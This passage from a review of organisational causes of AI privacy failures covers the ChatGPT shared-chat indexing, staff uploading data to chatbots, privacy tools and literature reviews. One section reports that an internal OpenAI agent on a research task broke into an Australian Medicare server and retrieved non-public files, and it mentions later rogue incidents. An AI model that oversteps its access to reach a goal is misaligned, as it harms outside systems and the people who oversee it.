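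OpenAI removed the option on 31 July. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment and conceded that it had given people too many chances to share things by accident. He said the company was working to have the conversations removed from search results. OpenAI could not control copies that other people had already made.

King and colleagues write that OpenAI posted the chats for search engines to index and removed the feature after a public backlash. That is accurate but leaves out the tick box, through which each user had in some sense agreed. The failure was in the design and did not involve an attacker or a model repeating its training data. Many people who share a link with a colleague do not expect strangers to find it through a search engine.

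OpenAI did not disclose who had proposed or approved the feature, or whether it had gone through a privacy review. A review might not have prevented the problem, because the tick box would have satisfied a reviewer who checked only whether users gave consent. The reviewer would have needed to ask, as Ted typically did at Google, whether users would understand what was going to happen to their data.

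Users mostly learned about the problem from the news, and the main visible consequence for OpenAI was losing a minor feature. King and colleagues found that Amazon also made shared Nova chats available to search engines, although it removed the user's name. Removing the name gives limited protection, because someone who asks a chatbot to improve their CV will probably include their name, employer and home town in the chat.

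### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This is the best documented of the three cases because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November. The table draws mainly on the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

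| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
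| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies have learned of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 96 |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

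The privacy harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or other personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

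Marles also said that the system had not been compromised in any way. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, in which the company reported that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a test file on the server. The case is best understood as a near miss, because an agent looking for health data got into a government health server and what it found there happened not to be about individuals.

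It is not publicly known who at OpenAI decided to give this agent internet access. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so someone must have configured it that way or accepted the configuration. Nobody is known to have told it to break into anything. The *Terms of Reference* from the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C) attribute the incident to "mis-aligned activity" by a non-public model during an internet research task. This description of the model's behaviour does not explain why nothing stopped it.

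The only review that OpenAI is known to have carried out came after the breach, which its security team found while looking back over what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." A delay in finding one break-in among that many runs is understandable, but the delay in reporting it is harder to excuse. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and took at least another 29 days to tell the agency.

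OpenAI then reported it in an email about a "security vulnerability", sent to an address for tip-offs that the agency's staff checked once a day. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody dealt with it until the following afternoon.

The government was slow as well. Services Australia's security chief told other technology executives about a possible flaw on 14 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. The agency had people responsible for checking the inbox and confirming the flaw, but either nobody was clearly responsible for telling the rest of the government, or whoever was responsible waited for confirmation. Still, the agency and the government together took far less time than OpenAI.

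OpenAI apologised on 29 September, saying in a statement, "We should have handled our response better" (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). It promised an Australian task force and support from a $1 billion fund, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was due to appear before a government committee in October. In Bovens's terms, the committee could act as a forum for the company, although an executive speaking for the whole company need not identify the people who made the decisions.

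Under the terms of reference for the government's own review, PM&C examined how well the government had prepared and responded, what AI companies should have to report, and whether existing laws were adequate. The review did not set out to establish who had done what at OpenAI. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but had not published the full report by 11 November, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

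Australia now plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise developers for failing to report security incidents "rapidly." A review also suggested a new offence for companies that develop a harmful AI model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government had said it would pursue criminal charges if possible. When journalists asked in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

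New reporting rules would fill a gap. Data breach laws usually require a company to report the exposure of personal information, and OpenAI believed none had been exposed. A privacy specialist there who applied only those laws might reasonably have concluded that the company had nothing to report.

### Staff who put personal data into AI tools

In the three cases above, the developer of the AI system made the important decisions. An organisation can also cause a privacy failure when its staff use someone else's chatbot. The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority is an Australian state agency that helps people recover from disasters. In March 2025, one of its former contractors uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT with details of people who had applied to a scheme for homes in flood-prone areas.

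The upload may have affected up to 3,000 people, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The agency found no evidence that outsiders had accessed the data. It told the public on 6 October, almost seven months after the upload. It also notified the state's privacy commissioner and issued new guidance restricting the use of unauthorised AI platforms. An independent review was still under way at the time of the database's report. The case shows that one person can expose thousands of people's details without building, buying or approving an AI system, although a single case cannot show how common unapproved tools are.

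The difference between consumer and business terms makes unapproved tools riskier. Suppose a council has a contract for a chatbot whose supplier agrees not to train on the council's data. If a caseworker uses a free personal account instead, that agreement does not cover the conversation, even though the two products may look almost identical.

Nirschl and colleagues ran an online survey of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work. They asked whether participants' employers had policies on generative AI, such as restrictions or measures to raise awareness. They also measured how worried participants were about privacy in general and how much they knew about the way ChatGPT stores and processes data.

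Participants generally knew little about what happens to their data. Those whose employers had a policy knew more and used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. People with stronger privacy concerns used it less often and for fewer tasks, especially if their employer had no policy. The researchers suggest that people without guidance from their employer rely on their own concerns and knowledge.

The survey cannot show that policies cause people to learn more. An employer that writes an AI policy may also hire people who know more about technology, or may be in an industry where AI is a common topic. The data are also old. Nirschl and colleagues collected them five months after ChatGPT's Enterprise plan launched, which puts the survey in early 2024. They did not record which version participants used, and someone on a business plan may have had less reason to worry about their data being used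 for training than someone on a free account.

The most important limitation is that the researchers measured how often people used ChatGPT and for how many purposes, not what they typed into it. A nurse who uses a chatbot twice a month and pastes in a patient's notes each time creates more risk than a colleague who uses it daily to tidy up meeting agendas. The wider use among people covered by a policy could therefore be good or bad for privacy. Clear rules may have shown them which tasks were safe, or permission may have encouraged them to enter more kinds of data.

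### Why knowing about a risk often isn't enough

Among participants whose employers had a policy, those who knew more about how ChatGPT handles data did not use it significantly differently. This fits the distinction Das and colleagues make between awareness, motivation and ability. A course may teach a caseworker that chatbots can store personal data, but it does not reduce the amount the caseworker has to write.

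An employee who uses the chatbot benefits immediately, finishing an hour's work in five minutes. The risk is uncertain, may not appear for months and mostly affects other people. The people in the New South Wales spreadsheet had no say in the upload and could not have known about it. Each time an employee pastes in customers' details without any visible consequence, they find the warnings less convincing, even if the data has been on a supplier's server throughout.

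People who are generally aware of privacy risks may still lack the facts they need for a particular decision. Many know that health data are sensitive, but far fewer will know that their personal account allows training by default, that the setting to stop it is in a menu they have never opened, or that a company may keep a chat for five years. King and colleagues needed a research team and 28 documents to work out the terms of six chatbots, and still had gaps. It is unrealistic to expect an office worker to do this before using a chatbot to summarise an email.

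Worry does not reliably produce careful use either. In the survey, respondents who worried more used ChatGPT less overall. An employer that frightens its staff may therefore reduce the number who use AI without making the rest any better at deciding what to leave out.

### What restrictions can and cannot do

If an employer has a written rule against unapproved tools, employees can't claim they didn't know, and the employer has grounds to act against anyone who ignores it. The rule also helps a junior employee refuse when a manager asks them to put a client list into a chatbot. But employees can still break the rule, and in New South Wales the new guidance came only after the upload.

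Technical restrictions are stronger. An employer can block chatbot websites on work computers, but this does not stop an employee from retyping a paragraph or photographing the screen with a personal phone. The employer can also limit who may download data. If a contractor can view applications one at a time but cannot export them all, a single careless upload will expose one household rather than thousands. This limit works even on people who have skipped the training, and it does not depend on a list of banned websites that goes out of date whenever a new chatbot appears.

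Banning chatbots altogether deprives staff of a tool that many find useful. Some may keep using chatbots in secret, where their employer can't see what they are doing. Nirschl and colleagues found no sign that different types of policy affected use differently, but their survey of 224 people could easily have missed a modest difference. Their results don't justify choosing either a ban or training over the other.

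Providing an approved chatbot is probably the most practical measure, because staff save the same time under better terms. But even if the contract bars the supplier from training on the chats, they remain on its computers, where a wrong storage setting can expose them. Staff also need a legal basis, not just the IT department's approval, to use a customer's data for a new purpose. The company also has to keep the approved tool good enough that employees don't prefer the one on their phones.

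### Failures that never become public

Publicly known privacy failures are not representative of all such failures. An organisation that notices and corrects a minor incident may have no duty to tell anyone outside. Other incidents may go unnoticed, since an employee who pastes a record into a chatbot may leave no trace the employer can see.

Developers can also miss their own failures. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and began a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It disclosed four more incidents in October. Two of these were "critical", but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Not all of the incidents concerned personal data, but a leak of personal data could go unnoticed in the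 same way.

Counting incidents can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Official totals have the same problem because they leave out breaches that organisations missed. Australian businesses and government bodies reported 1,113 data breaches of all kinds in 2024, up from 893 in 2023, according to Privacy Commissioner figures cited by ANAO, Australia's national audit office.

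Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be publicised than others. Journalists could find the shared ChatGPT conversations with an ordinary search, and all three developer cases involve OpenAI, whose product is the best known. A small firm that trains a model on its customers' messages without telling them may never attract a reporter or a regulator. Publicised cases can show how a failure happened and how long people waited to hear about it, but not how often such failures occur or which companies have the most.

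Australia's planned reporting rules should reveal more security incidents, but they will not show when a privacy engineer persuaded a team to drop a feature, or when an executive overruled the engineer and nothing went wrong.

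## Tests of tools and training for people who are not privacy experts

Several tools help people without privacy expertise notice more privacy risks or describe them better, at least during an experiment. There is much less evidence that these people then build more private products. Most of the tools add knowledge or skill, and hardly any of them change the deadlines and promotion rules that product teams say cause them to neglect privacy.

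### How Privy works

*Privy* describes a tool of the same name that guides people through a privacy impact assessment of an AI product idea. The research group that produced the taxonomy of twelve AI privacy risks designed it for people who are not privacy specialists, because existing assessment forms take a lot of work, require expertise and have not been adapted to AI.

The researchers first adapted Farsight, an existing tool for imagining the harms of AI, and tried this prototype with 11 AI and privacy practitioners from eight companies. In one-hour sessions, the practitioners applied it to products they had worked on. It helped them think of misuse, which one had been reluctant to do ("don't really like assuming our user doing something pretty bad"). But some found the number of risks overwhelming, and they wanted to see which feature caused which risk. They also asked for help with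 ranking the risks and reducing them, and for more control over the text that the language model wrote. The final version has five steps:

1. Describe the product's purpose, the data it needs and an example of its use.
2. List intended and unintended uses, and who would benefit from or exploit each one.
3. Summarise what the AI can do and what data and infrastructure this requires.
4. Choose risks from the taxonomy, explain how each could arise and whom it would affect, rate its relevance and severity, and rank the risks.
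5. Write a plan to reduce the risks, and rate how well it deals with each one.

The user ends up with a report to share with colleagues.

Privy has two versions: a worksheet in Google Docs and a website where a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, suggests uses of the product, summarises its capabilities and gives an example of each of the twelve risks. For the final step, the model only provides questions, such as how users could limit or delete the data the product collects. The questions draw on the three barriers of awareness, motivation and ability, applied to the product's users instead of the team.

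### A meeting assistant, from description to plan

In the main test, each participant assessed one of two ideas that the researchers supplied. One was an assistant that would run in the background of an online meeting, then send users a summary and a list of follow-up tasks. It would need video and audio from their devices. The example below combines remarks from several participants.

The intended use, turning a discussion into a list of tasks, would benefit the people in the meeting. One participant thought of an unintended use, in which managers could check how much each person had spoken to judge how engaged they were. The taxonomy category for this is surveillance. Practitioners chose it more often than any other risk for this product, and all seven privacy experts who reviewed the idea put it among their top three risks.

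Participants suggested making it obvious to everyone in the meeting that the assistant was collecting data, and strictly limiting which employees could see the data. Neither measure would stop the manager, because an employee who sees the notice may not be free to leave the meeting, and the manager may well have permission to see the data. It would be more effective to delete the recording once the summary is ready and never report how much anyone spoke. But that would change the product, so a product manager would probably have to agree.

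### How privacy experts rated the reports

The researchers used their professional networks to recruit 24 practitioners who were not privacy experts, including engineers, designers and researchers, and randomly assigned 12 to each version. Each participant had 25 minutes to describe three risks and 15 minutes to write a plan, which produced 72 risks and 24 plans. Thirteen privacy experts then rated four reports each, without knowing which version the practitioner had used. They scored their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

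| Statement | Worksheet | Language model version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 4.06 | 5.09 | 1.03 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 4.49 | 5.46 | 0.97 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 3.35 | 4.37 | 1.02 |
| The plan is a good starting point for the team | 3.42 | 4.69 | 1.27 |
| The plan is tailored to the product | 3.46 | 4.96 | 1.50 |
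| The plan is practical | 3.42 | 4.42 | 1.00 |

All six differences are statistically significant. For overall report quality, the researchers' regression coefficient was 2.45, so the odds of a higher rating were about 12 times as high with the language model (e^2.45 ≈ 11.6). With only 24 reports, the true figure could be much lower or higher.

On this scale, 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 means "slightly agree", so the experts were lukewarm about the worksheet users' plans. Practitioners who used either version were more confident, rating their own plans effective for 56 of the 72 risks. They also found the two versions about equally easy to use and equally useful. Each person had tried only one version and so could not compare them, but the result suggests that user satisfaction is a poor sign of a good assessment.

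The study compared two versions of Privy only with each other, so it cannot show how much either improves on an ordinary assessment form or a blank page. After using Privy, ten of the 24 practitioners saw more risks or fewer benefits in the product idea, but 40 minutes of thinking about privacy might have had that effect without any tool.

The experts' priorities also suggest that a non-expert can describe a real risk well and still miss one that a specialist would put first. Four of the seven experts who reviewed the meeting assistant chose exclusion (a lack of notice or control) as a top risk, but it appeared only twice in the 12 practitioners' reports on that product. Identification and exposure appeared four times each, and no expert chose either as a top risk. These numbers are small.

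### When a language model suggests the risks

Some participants copied the model's suggestions into their reports unchanged, so part of the improvement may reflect the model's writing more than the practitioners' understanding. The researchers did not test what people could do afterwards without the tool.

Participants recognised the danger of accepting the model's suggestions without scrutiny. One warned that a less experienced colleague might think, "sure, this looks good, and accept." Another deliberately wrote down their own ideas before reading the model's. Some were also willing to reject suggestions, and one dismissed the advice to obtain consent as too basic.

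To limit over-reliance, the researchers use "design friction", which makes suggestions slightly harder to accept. Users must rate the relevance and severity of a suggested risk before they can include it, and they get questions instead of finished plans. This is sensible, but a hurried user can rate both "high" without thinking. Participants proposed stronger measures, such as hiding the suggestions until the user has written something and showing fewer at once. To measure over-reliance directly, researchers could plant an irrelevant risk among the suggestions, or leave out a serious one, and count how many users notice.

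### Whether a good report changes the product

Participants used Privy in one 90-minute session, on ideas that were not their own, and never had to defend their reports to a manager. The test does not show whether people would use the tool at work, whether managers would accept its advice or whether products would change.

Several participants were doubtful. One could already imagine a boss saying that privacy was not the first priority. Another said that leaders would decide whether to follow the advice or "still push the feature out." A third thought that developers' reports would never reach leadership, because developers would not want to get into trouble by admitting they had missed something. This is a serious problem because people may have reason to avoid a tool that documents risks.

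The researchers nevertheless call the quality of the reports an early sign that such tools can give practitioners more say in privacy decisions. The participants' comments suggest otherwise. A better test would be to give Privy to some product teams for a year and compare the data they collect, the features they drop and their managers' responses with those of similar teams without it. The researchers also call for long-term trials with real teams.

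### Reminders and access to an expert

In *Sorry for bugging you so much*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked at finished code instead of written assessments. They asked 30 professional developers in Germany to work on a health app for up to five hours. The app did not involve AI, but the tasks raised familiar privacy questions. The app had to delete a user's data on request, let doctors search past treatments and email advertisements to users.

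Ten developers received instructions that did not mention privacy. Another ten were told to comply with privacy law, and the last ten were told the same and could also chat with a privacy expert. Each group made about 30 attempts in total.

| Group | Fully compliant | Partly compliant |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 1 | 2 |
| Reminder | 3 | 3 |
| Reminder and expert | 7 | 1 |

The order is encouraging, but each group had ten people, so the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also counted unfinished tasks as non-compliant, so some failures reflect a lack of time more than neglect of privacy.

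Many developers seemed to know more than they put into practice. In interviews afterwards, 28 of the 30 said doctors should not be able to see every patient's data, but only six had fully built this protection. Twenty-two mentioned users would have to consent to advertisements, but only two had built any consent check. Some may have thought of these points only when the interviewer asked.

Only four of the ten developers who could contact the expert did so. Those four produced five of their group's seven fully compliant solutions, although they may have cared more about privacy from the start. One developer who did not contact the expert was afraid of asking too much, and the one who used the chat most apologised for it. A company that offers expert advice may therefore do better if the expert approaches the team first.

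### Cards, games and workshops

*SoK* (Wijesundara, Warren and Arachchilage, 2025) reviews 32 papers on privacy aids that developers or software students had tried. The papers cover 28 aids, most of which help with a specific job, such as writing privacy requirements, checking code or producing a privacy label for an app store. Only two are meant mainly for education and awareness, and researchers had tested five of the 28 only on students.

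Some aids turn a checklist into a group discussion. LINDDUN GO is a set of cards that describe privacy threats with examples, so that developers and privacy experts can look for these threats together. Students and professionals found it easier to use than the full method it is based on. Privacy Ideation Cards explain legal and design principles. They led software students to discuss their projects in more depth, but the researchers did not examine whether the students applied what they had learned.

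In Threat Poker, team members use cards to estimate how serious a threat is and then how much work it would take to deal with it. Players only imagine attacks, so a team could use the game to discuss whether an outsider might extract customers' messages from a model, but would have to attack the model to find out. The game's developers tested it only on students.

One of the 28 aids is a workshop that deals with motivation. Developers identify and rank security and privacy problems, then practise presenting the solutions to product managers as business benefits. The workshop encouraged developers to involve product managers in decisions about these problems, but it worked only where the team leader was supportive.

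*PrivacyMotiv* tries to motivate designers through empathy. The designer chooses a fictional user, such as a survivor of abuse, and a language model writes a story in which the planned product harms that person. The tool then marks the steps in the design that caused the harm. The paper gives a real example from Spotify, which lets people see what their friends are playing. One user noticed that an ex-partner listened only in the car, so the user could tell when she was going somewhere.

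Sixteen designers each reviewed one fictional feature with their usual methods and another with the tool. With the tool, they found 59% more privacy problems and proposed 70% more redesigns. The Privy study had no such comparison with people's normal practice. But finding more problems does not necessarily make a review better, and participants knew which method was new. They also reported stronger motivation, which may not last under deadline pressure.

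### Privacy champions

A privacy champion promotes privacy within an organisation, encourages colleagues and helps them solve problems. Iwaya and colleagues point out that this person need not be a privacy expert. A champion can influence motivation every day, whereas a workshop ends after a few hours. Colleagues may also find it easier to ask someone on their own team.

The evidence comes from interviews rather than trials. Yao and colleagues summarise earlier research in which privacy champions struggled with a negative privacy culture, competing priorities and limited tools. The champions relied on informal conversations and on managers who would speak up for privacy. Tools are lacking partly because of how development platforms are designed. *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* (2022) argues that these platforms often treat privacy as a secondary feature, which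 encourages developers to leave it until later.

Interviews with champions cannot show whether their teams build more private products than other teams do. Champions also need time for the role, because the work could otherwise slow their promotion.

### Rules that software can check

Software can check some privacy rules without depending on people to remember them or care about them. PrivacyCAT, which WhatsApp uses, sends artificial personal data through a test version of the software and tracks where it goes. It can detect, for example, when a code change would write sensitive data to a log. Wijesundara and colleagues report that in two years of use it helped WhatsApp find privacy flaws before they reached users. This is stronger evidence of practical value than a laboratory test, although PrivacyCAT was not designed to detect what an AI model has memorised.

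In *PACT*, Park, Sayom and colleagues (2026) start from an organisation's written commitments. Their software records each commitment with its source and scope, and the team turns suitable ones into automatic checks. One test used a dataset from wearable sensors. The team derived nine checks from the research protocol, which excluded raw media and direct identifiers from the release. The clean dataset passed eight, and the ninth gave a warning because the protocol had no requirement on that point. The team then made eight versions with forbidden content, and the software caught all of them. Because the team planted these violations, the test does not show how many real mistakes the checks would miss.

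A dataset can also meet every written commitment and still reveal a lot. Park and colleagues examined two releases of hospital records, each with newly generated patient identifiers. For records with matching content in both releases, a simulated attacker who compared details such as age, sex and laboratory results ranked the matching record first more than 97% of the time. This broke no commitment, because the documents included a promise of new identifiers but no promise that records could not be matched. A company that promises only to remove names from its training data could likewise pass a check against its written commitments while customers remain easy to recognise.

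PACT does not enforce rules or decide whether something is legal. One of its prototype checks runs on the computer of the person uploading the data, so that person could bypass it with modified software.

### Why incentives remain mostly untouched

| Approach | Main barrier addressed | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Privy | Awareness and ability | Randomised, with blind expert ratings, but no group without the tool |
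| PrivacyMotiv | Motivation and awareness | Small comparison with designers' usual methods |
| Privacy reminder | Awareness | Small laboratory experiment that examined code |
| Expert available by chat | Ability | Same experiment, but most developers did not use the chat |
| Cards and games | Awareness | Trials of ease of use or discussion, some only with students |
| Motivational workshop | Motivation | Trial with professional developers, dependent on supportive leaders |
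| Privacy champions | Motivation | Interviews only |
| PrivacyCAT | Ability | Two years of use at one company |
| PACT | Ability | Planted violations in one dataset |

Most of these approaches address awareness or ability. Three mainly address motivation, by trying to make people care more about privacy or argue for it better, but they do not change what the company rewards. None of the tests altered promotion rules, extended a deadline or gave anyone the power to stop a launch.

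This is partly because incentives are hard to study. A researcher can give someone a worksheet for 90 minutes, but can't change a company's promotion rules. A company could run this experiment by counting privacy work towards promotion in some departments a year before others, then comparing the departments' products.

Automated checks could change incentives more directly if a company blocked every release that failed one, as a privacy review can hold up a launch. But someone senior would have to make the check compulsory and refuse to switch it off when a deadline approaches.

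## Literature reviews: how far research covers human and organisational causes

Some researchers complain that work on AI privacy concentrates on models and attacks and neglects the people and organisations behind them. Literature reviews, which collect and compare earlier studies, show that this is true of leading technical conferences. But in other fields, well over a hundred studies describe how low priority, tight deadlines and lack of expertise hold back responsible AI work in companies. Very few of these studies test a remedy, and published lists of AI privacy risks still contain little detail about organisational causes.

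### What technical conferences publish

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, give the best evidence for the complaint. They collected 1,322 papers on AI privacy published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading machine learning, language processing and security conferences. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to sort the papers by the kind of privacy incident each could help explain or prevent.

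| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A model leaks its training data | 48.4% |
| Users' chats are exposed through a provider's security failure or terms they did not understand | 43.6% |
| A model infers sensitive facts about someone | 5.8% |
| An agent or connected tool leaks data it was given | 2.0% |
| An AI search tool gathers scattered facts about someone | 0.2% |

Much of the research on the exposure of users' chats deals with techniques such as federated learning and homomorphic encryption, which limit what a provider can see, although the subject also includes consent and company policies. A paper on faster encryption counts towards the 43.6% even if it does not cover who at the company chose to keep the chats. Mireshghallah and Li did not count papers about organisational decisions separately, but there are probably few at these conferences.

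They attribute the imbalance to the large research communities that have formed around particular techniques. This is plausible because a community with its own methods and benchmarks can keep producing papers whether or not companies adopt the technique.

The result is limited by the choice of sources. The eight conferences did not include CHI, the human-computer interaction conference where Lee and colleagues published their taxonomy of twelve risks, and the review covered no law or management journals. The smallest percentages are also less reliable, because the researchers checked the model's sorting on 50 papers, of which only about four would have belonged to the three rarest kinds. But a few errors there would not change the finding that two kinds of incident account for 92% of the papers.

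### A taxonomy in which every study mentions human error

Billiris, Gill and Bandara (2025) criticise existing approaches to AI privacy on similar grounds in *Privacy in the Age of AI: A Taxonomy of Data Risks*. Their paper is unrelated to the opinion article in Communications of the ACM with the same main title. They searched seven databases for work published since 2020 and narrowed 633 results to 45 studies. "Studies" is a loose term, because the 45 include two NIST frameworks, an ISACA survey and the taxonomy by Lee and colleagues.

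The researchers identified 19 risks from these studies and sorted them into four categories. Their table gives the number of studies that mention each risk, and the totals below are the sums of those numbers.

| Category | Risks | Mentions | Share of all mentions | Most mentioned risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 127 | 26.7% | Memorisation of training data (42) |
| Insider threat | 4 | 123 | 25.8% | Human error (45) |
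| Infrastructure | 5 | 120 | 25.2% | Configuration errors (34) |
| Dataset | 5 | 106 | 22.3% | Insufficient anonymisation (35) |
| Total | 19 | 476 | 100% | |

Billiris and colleagues report human error as the most common risk, at 9.45%. A reader could easily take this to mean that about one study in ten mentions it, or that it causes about one privacy failure in ten. Both readings are wrong:

1. The 45 studies contain 476 mentions of the 19 risks, counting each risk at most once per study.
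2. Human error accounts for 45 of those mentions, and 45 / 476 is 9.45%.
3. Since there are only 45 studies, every one of them mentions human error.

The paper itself makes this mistake. It states that 25.87% "of the analysed studies" identify human factors, when all of them do. The 25.87% is roughly the insider category's share of mentions. It misdescribes the figures for the other three categories in the same way.

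The corrected figure weakens the researchers' complaint that the literature ignores people, because by that count every study mentions human error. But a source needs very little to count as mentioning a topic. The table lists the NIST Privacy Framework, a general guide to managing privacy, as a source on memorisation, and a comparison of algorithms for detecting network intrusions as a source on human error.

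Human error may be tied with memorisation for first place. The table gives the count for memorisation as 42 but lists all 45 studies by number, which would make the two risks equal. The lists and counts disagree for about half of the 19 risks, usually by only a few studies, so the table is reliable as a rough guide but not as an exact ranking.

### Why mentions do not measure harm

The number of mentions shows what researchers write about, not what goes wrong in practice. A paper with one sentence on human error and twenty pages on attacks counts as one mention of each. Several of the 45 studies are reviews, so the total can include the same original finding several times.

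Some risks are also easier to study. A researcher can test a membership inference attack, which reveals whether someone's record was in the training data, on a public model without anyone's permission. To study how often employees send customer files to the wrong person, a researcher would need a company's permission to see its records.

Even the category totals depend on how finely the researchers divided the risks. Their definition of human error covers both sending data to the wrong recipient and mishandling sensitive files. If they had treated these as two risks and found both in every study, the insider category would have 168 of 521 mentions, or 32%, and would be the largest of the four. They could also have moved configuration errors from infrastructure to the insider category, since people configure systems, and that change alone would raise the insider share to 33%.

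Billiris and colleagues present the even spread across the four categories as a finding and conclude that all four need equal attention. The percentages are similar largely because they put four or five risks in each category. Their advice to consider people as well as technology is sensible, but it does not follow from these percentages.

### What the insider category leaves out

The insider category contains malicious employees, human error, excessive access rights and poor training. In each case, an employee does something wrong or could too easily do so. None of these risks concerns who is accountable for a decision, what the company rewards or who can delay a launch.

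A manager might decide to train a chatbot on three years of customers' messages without telling the customers. The manager is authorised to use the data, makes no technical mistake and means no harm. None of the 19 risks clearly covers that decision, although one might apply if the company had kept the messages too long. In the taxonomy by Lee and colleagues, it would count as secondary use and exclusion.

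Elsewhere in the paper, Billiris and colleagues state that organisations with established AI governance frameworks have significantly fewer privacy incidents. This would be an important result, but they give no figures and cite only a general survey of generative AI security and an article on risk governance in China. The claim needs to be tested by comparing organisations with and without such frameworks before anyone relies on it.

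### Taxonomies built from incidents

A review of real incidents gives organisational causes much more weight. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024. Like Lee and colleagues, they used the AIAAIC repository, but they coded each incident's causes and responsible parties as well as the type of harm. An incident could have several causes.

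| Kind of cause | Incidents (of 202) | Most common cause of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 (58%) | Lack of informed consent or transparency (81) |
| Human | 69 (34%) | Deliberate abuse of AI tools (54) |
| Technical | 25 (12%) | Errors and malfunctions (21) |
| Developer | 10 (5%) | Building in unethical or intrusive functions (10) |
| Governmental | 8 (4%) | Gaps in the law (5) |
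| Not reported | 15 (7%) | |

In 28 incidents, companies reused data to train AI, and the researchers traced 25 of these to a lack of consent or transparency. These incidents are the clearest counterexample to the claim that AI privacy taxonomies overlook organisations. A manager who trains a chatbot on old messages would fit the same category.

The word "human" refers to different people in the two taxonomies. In Billiris and colleagues' taxonomy, it covers employees, mostly their mistakes. In Hadan and colleagues' taxonomy, it refers mainly to outsiders who misuse AI, for instance by making fake nude images of classmates. Only four of Hadan and colleagues' 202 incidents involved malicious employees, and their taxonomy has no separate category for employees' ordinary mistakes, the most mentioned risk in Billiris and colleagues' taxonomy.

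The researchers did not separate privacy from ethics, and 78 of the incidents involved fake content or impersonation, so the 58% is not an estimate for privacy failures in general. The counts also depend on which incidents became public, as in the taxonomy by Lee and colleagues. Hadan and colleagues acknowledge that incidents involving internal processes are underrepresented.

The sample also left out many relevant cases. The researchers checked 20 reports without a privacy or ethics label, and 12 fitted their definitions. If that share held for the roughly 400 other unlabelled reports, the sample excluded more relevant incidents than it included. The researchers judged that the extra cases showed the same patterns, but 20 reports are too few to establish this.

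A deeper problem with calling a lack of consent a cause is that it describes what the company failed to do, not why, and different reasons call for different remedies. Lee and colleagues treated much the same failure as a type of risk, exclusion, which suggests that the two teams described the same events at the same depth.

Other classifications record even less about organisations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes several that incident databases use. One codes technical causes of failure, and another, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, codes the responsible entity, whether the act was intentional, and its timing. The second scheme would code an executive who turns on training by default and a teenager who makes a deepfake in much the same way, since both are humans who acted intentionally after the product's release.

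### What 161 studies of responsible AI found

The largest source of research on organisations themselves is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which Deng, Balayn and colleagues published in August 2026. They reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, excluding papers that proposed a tool without involving any practitioners. They read every paper themselves, without using generative AI. The number of such studies grew from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024.

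More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners said that teams were understaffed and, because product teams set the schedule, had too little time to evaluate fairness or privacy properly. Managers often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had more difficulty than large companies because many were struggling to survive.

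These are also counts of mentions, and "more than 120" is a round figure without a breakdown. A study in which a few interviewees complained about deadlines would count as much as one in which everybody did. Still, the figure is much better evidence than the mentions of human error, because the researchers questioned practitioners directly. The same complaint also recurs across different years, jobs and methods, so it is unlikely to be the view of only a few unhappy teams.

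Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness of responsible AI from the knowledge needed to practise it, and found that awareness had risen faster. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Participants in more recent studies could usually explain why such issues mattered. The most persuasive example comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt that people around them had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Because the participants were the same, a different choice of interviewees cannot explain the result, as it could in most comparisons between studies.

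More than 120 studies (a rounded figure) reported that practitioners lacked expertise or training, even when responsible AI was part of their job. In a 2023 study by Sarathy and colleagues, practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy and federated learning. Practitioners appeared more knowledgeable in *We are not Future-ready*, whose participants included many developers with doctorates.

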